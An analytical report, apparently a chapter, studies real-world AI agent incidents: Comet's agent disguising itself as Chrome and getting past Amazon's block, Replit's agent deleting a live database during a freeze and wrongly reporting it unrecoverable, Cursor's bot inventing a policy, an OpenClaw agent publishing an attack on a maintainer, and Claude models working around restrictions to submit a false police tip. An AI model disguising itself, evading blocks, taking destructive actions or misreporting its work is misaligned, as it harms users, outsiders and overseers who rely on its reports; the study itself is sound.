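### The shopper that looked like Chrome

Perplexity's Comet browser has a built-in agent, which the courts call the Assistant. It can shop on Amazon while the user is logged in to her account.

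Amazon gave its version of events in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter of 31 October 2025 from its lawyer, Moez Kaba. Kaba traces the dispute to November 2024, when Perplexity bought goods for its customers through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. Perplexity then agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies had settled terms. In August 2025, Amazon found Comet's agent in the store, presenting itself as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, and Perplexity refused. Amazon blocked Comet, but within 24 hours a new version got past the block.

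According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block its Comet Assistant. Amazon would probably have blocked the Assistant from its store if Perplexity had identified it.

Amazon knew who made Comet and whose account it was using, but could not readily tell the agent's requests from the customer's. Perplexity could have settled this by signing the agent's requests, but Amazon depended on it choosing to do so. Amazon could also identify the agent's requests by studying its traffic, but had to start again when Comet changed.

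Kaba gave good reasons for wanting to know when the agent was present. Perplexity's terms allowed it to collect passwords and payment details, and a security audit had found that Comet would follow a phishing email to a malicious site and ask its user for her bank login. His complaint about Comet's shopping is weaker, because he wrote that it "may not select the best price" but gave no example of a customer who had overpaid.

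SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Perplexity accused Amazon of "legal threats and intimidation to block innovation". According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity also said that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling. Amazon may have had both motives. An agent that ignores adverts would cost Amazon money even if the agent identified itself.

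### Who is visiting the store?

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and California's equivalent. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws by continuing after Amazon told it to stop. She barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered the company to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained, as Jones Day reports. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

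On 4 August, three Ninth Circuit judges vacated the injunction, which means they cancelled it. The CFAA punishes whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, so they first asked who had accessed Amazon's computers. The law firm WSGR explains that their answer depended on how Comet works:

1. The user's browser fetches a page from Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
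3. Perplexity's servers reply with an instruction for using the page.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the user's browser, which contacts Amazon again.

The court found that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's servers directly, because Perplexity's servers never communicate with them. It also found that Perplexity had not accessed them through the Assistant, because the user accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help. The Assistant itself could not be liable, since the law applies to people and the court considered the Assistant a tool, however advanced. The CFAA is also a criminal law, so the judges resolved doubts in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

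The judges were also unconvinced that Amazon needed an injunction. They treated its argument about prices and delivery as a complaint about a worse shopping experience, which did not prove that Amazon was losing customers' goodwill (Rijo, 2026, *Ninth Circuit frees Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon's hacking claim*).

Perplexity called the decision a victory for consumers' ability to choose AI tools, according to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Narrows CFAA Reach in Perplexity Agentic Commerce Ruling*. On 18 August, Amazon petitioned the full court for a rehearing, FindLaw reports. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

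The ruling treats the principal as the visitor when an agent works through her own browser. Ropes & Gray warn that the result might differ if the developer's servers contacted the site directly. Two ticket agents could therefore make identical purchases from an airline but have different legal positions depending on whose computer connected to the site. The design that is legally safer for the developer is also harder for the airline to detect, because the requests come from the customer's browser and IP address.

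### Does an agent have to identify itself?

The ruling does not give agents a right to conceal what they are. The judges did not need to decide that question, because Amazon's claim failed once they found that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's servers. As McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, they wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and left other kinds of claim open. In a footnote, they added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

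Those terms require agents to identify themselves, but IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that the terms are addressed to Amazon's users, not to companies like Perplexity. On that reading, the duty falls on shoppers, who can't control how Comet identifies itself and so can comply only by not using its agent on Amazon. Amazon could instead accuse Perplexity of interfering with its customer contracts, a kind of claim that WSGR lists as still open.

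Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and published McCarthy's article on his blog, worries that if sites could strictly enforce such terms, people might become liable just by visiting a site without checking its rules. But he also points out that Amazon had made its wishes clear, and that site owners need some legal power to keep attackers out. He expects courts to examine how much a developer helps its users' agents, and says nobody yet knows how much help would make the developer responsible.

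The AI disclosure laws discussed earlier probably would not help Amazon, because they protect people who interact with an AI, while Comet interacts with a web server.

Amazon has since turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the disputed statement concerns how Comet communicates with Amazon, the dispute could undermine the factual basis of the ruling.

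Amazon had also just started blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. Amazon still recognised Muse and showed its users a warning, so a large retailer can evidently detect some agents without their cooperation. A small hotel's website probably could not, and even Amazon's block on Comet had lasted less than a day.

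### Replit and the deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that by the eighth day he had complained of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data", though he still liked the agent's ideas and writing. On the ninth day, he discovered that the agent had deleted a live company database during a freeze on all changes.

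The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback to an earlier version was impossible, according to his posts reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*. But the rollback worked, and he recovered the data.

The agent may not have been trying to deceive Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reports that he considered whether it had made up its answer or did not know what recovery options existed. Unlike the agents in the studies of false completion reports, which exaggerated their success, this one exaggerated the harm it had done. An agent trying to hide a failure would have little reason to do that, so ignorance is at least as good an explanation as deception. The agent also said that it had "panicked", but a model's own explanation of its behaviour deserves little weight.

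The agent was therefore unreliable, and its account of its work was wrong. Lemkin could check the account only by attempting the rollback, and a more trusting user might have given up on recoverable data. Replit was in a better position than Lemkin to prevent the deletion. The freeze was an instruction to the agent, which could still change the live database. Removing its write access would have protected the data even if the agent had misunderstood or ignored the instruction.

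Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". According to NDTV, he promised Lemkin a refund and a review of the incident, and said that Replit had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones. Fortune adds that the company improved its rollback system and was developing a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing their code. These changes limit the damage an unreliable agent can do but do not make its reports more accurate.

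### Cursor's invented policy

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them emailed customer support, and "Sam" replied that, as a security measure, a subscription covered only one device. No such policy existed. Sam was an AI agent, but customers took it for a person. The user posted the answer on Reddit, where others said they were cancelling their subscriptions.

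Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company behind Cursor, replied publicly that customers could use several machines and that the wrong answer had come from an AI support bot. He later attributed the logouts to a software fault. The company refunded the user and began labelling AI answers in its support emails.

Sam's answer was false, and nobody had told the customers that it came from an AI. It was also plausible, because a one-device limit would explain why they were being logged out. They could have searched Cursor's published terms, but only the company could confirm that it had not introduced a new rule.

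A label might have made customers more sceptical, but Sam would still have been speaking for the company, and a customer with no other contact there might have acted on its answer anyway. To address the error itself, the company could have had a person review any reply that announced a new restriction.

### An agent with no known owner

Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Because coding agents had been sending the project a growing number of poor contributions, its maintainers decided that any new code must involve a person who can show that they understand it. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, explains this decision in a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026).

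In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Willison (2026) describes the proposal as clearly AI-generated and says the account ran on OpenClaw, a program for running autonomous agents. Shambaugh, a Python developer, rejected the proposal. The agent, which also used the name MJ Rathbun, then published an attack accusing him of discrimination and hypocrisy. Tom's Hardware reports in *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* that the agent later apologised.

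Shambaugh knew he was dealing with an AI but not who operated it, so he had nobody to ask to take the post down and nobody to hold responsible. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he contrasts this with the response of the news site Ars Technica after its article about the affair attributed AI-generated quotes to him. Readers knew whom to blame, the site admitted the mistake and the reporter apologised. The agent had no comparable reputation to protect, and its operator's reputation was safe as long as the operator stayed anonymous.

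Shambaugh also tried to find out whether the agent had acted on its own. Its activity on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code, continued day and night for 59 hours, and it published the attack eight hours into this period. He considers this good evidence of autonomy. Such continuous activity makes it unlikely that a person was typing every message, but an operator would have needed only a minute to request the post. Shambaugh accepts that he could not tell whether the operator had directed the attack. The agent's own statements did not settle the question, because it wrote that its operator had told it to stop wasting effort on arguments, but also that it had deployed itself.

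The operator later came forward anonymously and, according to Shambaugh's follow-up post *The Operator Came Forward* (copied on Longterm Wiki), described the agent as a social experiment to test whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it was doing. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

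Shambaugh wants rules that identify agents, make their owners traceable and their operators liable, and require online platforms to enforce these requirements. A traceable owner would have given him someone to contact on the first day. But GitHub could apply such a rule only to accounts it recognised as automated, and an operator who wanted to stay hidden could present the agent as a person. The operator could also avoid any rule that only AI companies enforce by running the agent on a private computer.

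### Claude's actions on real websites

A known operator can also be slow to notice what its agent has done. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

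In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's October article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*.

Anthropic was both the developer and the operator, so it was best placed to check what the model had done. The police could judge the tip only by its contents, and had little chance of tracing it to a particular model because it came through a web form. Records of an agent's actions protect outsiders only if the operator examines them soon enough to warn anyone affected.

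Anthropic called the impact of the incidents minimal, which is fair for this tip, since it ended up as spam. But if detectives had believed it, they could have spent two months following a false lead before learning where it came from, so the police had good reason to object to the delay.

In response, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This prevents more such accidents during tests but does not change how the models behave when customers connect them to the web. If evaluators replace live sites with copies, models may also become more likely to suspect they are being tested.

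In September, Anthropic had published an assessment of earlier incidents in which its models took offensive action during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic found that the models had kept to the exercises they were given, had sometimes tried to stop and had never tried to conceal evidence. It thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The false tip does not contradict this, because filling in a web form is not a cyberattack. But a model can involve outsiders without hacking anything, and Haiku is much less capable than Mythos 5, which had taken offensive action in those exercises.

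### What can a single case establish?

A single case can disprove a claim that something cannot happen. Until Replit's agent deleted a live database during a freeze in July 2025, a customer might have assumed that it could not. A case report can also show the order of events, which an average success rate leaves out. Cursor's users, for example, were already being logged out when they read about the invented policy, which helps to explain why they believed it.

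Case reports cannot show how often a failure happens, because the rate also depends on how many failures went unreported and how many times the agent could have failed but did not. Suppose ten deletions of live databases by coding agents become public in a year. The rate would be one in 100,000 jobs if those ten were a tenth of all such deletions and agents did 10 million jobs with access to live data, but one in 5,000 if they were half of all deletions and agents did 100,000 such jobs.

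The failures that become public are also unlikely to be typical. Lemkin posted about his trial as it happened. Shambaugh had used coding agents himself, recognised what had attacked him and had time to publish a reply the same day. He warns that "the next thousand people" will not be so well prepared. Amazon had the staff to trace Comet and the money to sue. A traveller whose agent overpaid by 40 euros would probably never find out, so such failures are likely to be missing from the record.

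Incident databases can misreport even well-known cases. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes "permanent data loss" to the agent, although Lemkin recovered the data. According to the summary, the agent invented data to cover up the deletion, but Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin was complaining about fake data before he discovered the deletion. Anyone who counted incidents from such entries would copy these errors.

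It is also hard to attribute a case to one missing condition, because several things usually went wrong together. One way to judge how much a condition mattered is to ask what would probably have happened if it had been met:

| Case | Suppose that | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Comet | The agent had identified itself | Amazon would have blocked it more easily, and the dispute over access would have remained |
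| Replit | The agent had described the damage accurately | It would still have deleted the database, but Lemkin could have restored it with less alarm |
| Cursor | The reply had carried an AI label | The policy would still have been false, but some customers might have questioned it |
| Matplotlib | Shambaugh had known the operator | The agent might still have published the attack, but he could have asked for its removal |
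| Philadelphia | Anthropic had checked its logs daily | The police would still have received the tip, but they could have learned its origin within days |

These are guesses, since each event happened only once. In the last four cases, the change would probably have reduced or shortened the harm without preventing the original error. The matplotlib case is the least certain, because a publicly named operator might have supervised the agent more closely from the start.

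Researchers can sometimes test such guesses by recreating an incident, as Järviniemi and colleagues did when they simulated Mythos 5's attack on real people. Replit could give its agent a copy of Lemkin's project and repeat the freeze a hundred times, both with and without giving the agent permission to change the database. That would show how often the agent ignores the instruction under those conditions, and whether removing the permission prevents the loss. Researchers can't rerun the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, because its outcome depended on the decisions of two companies and several judges.
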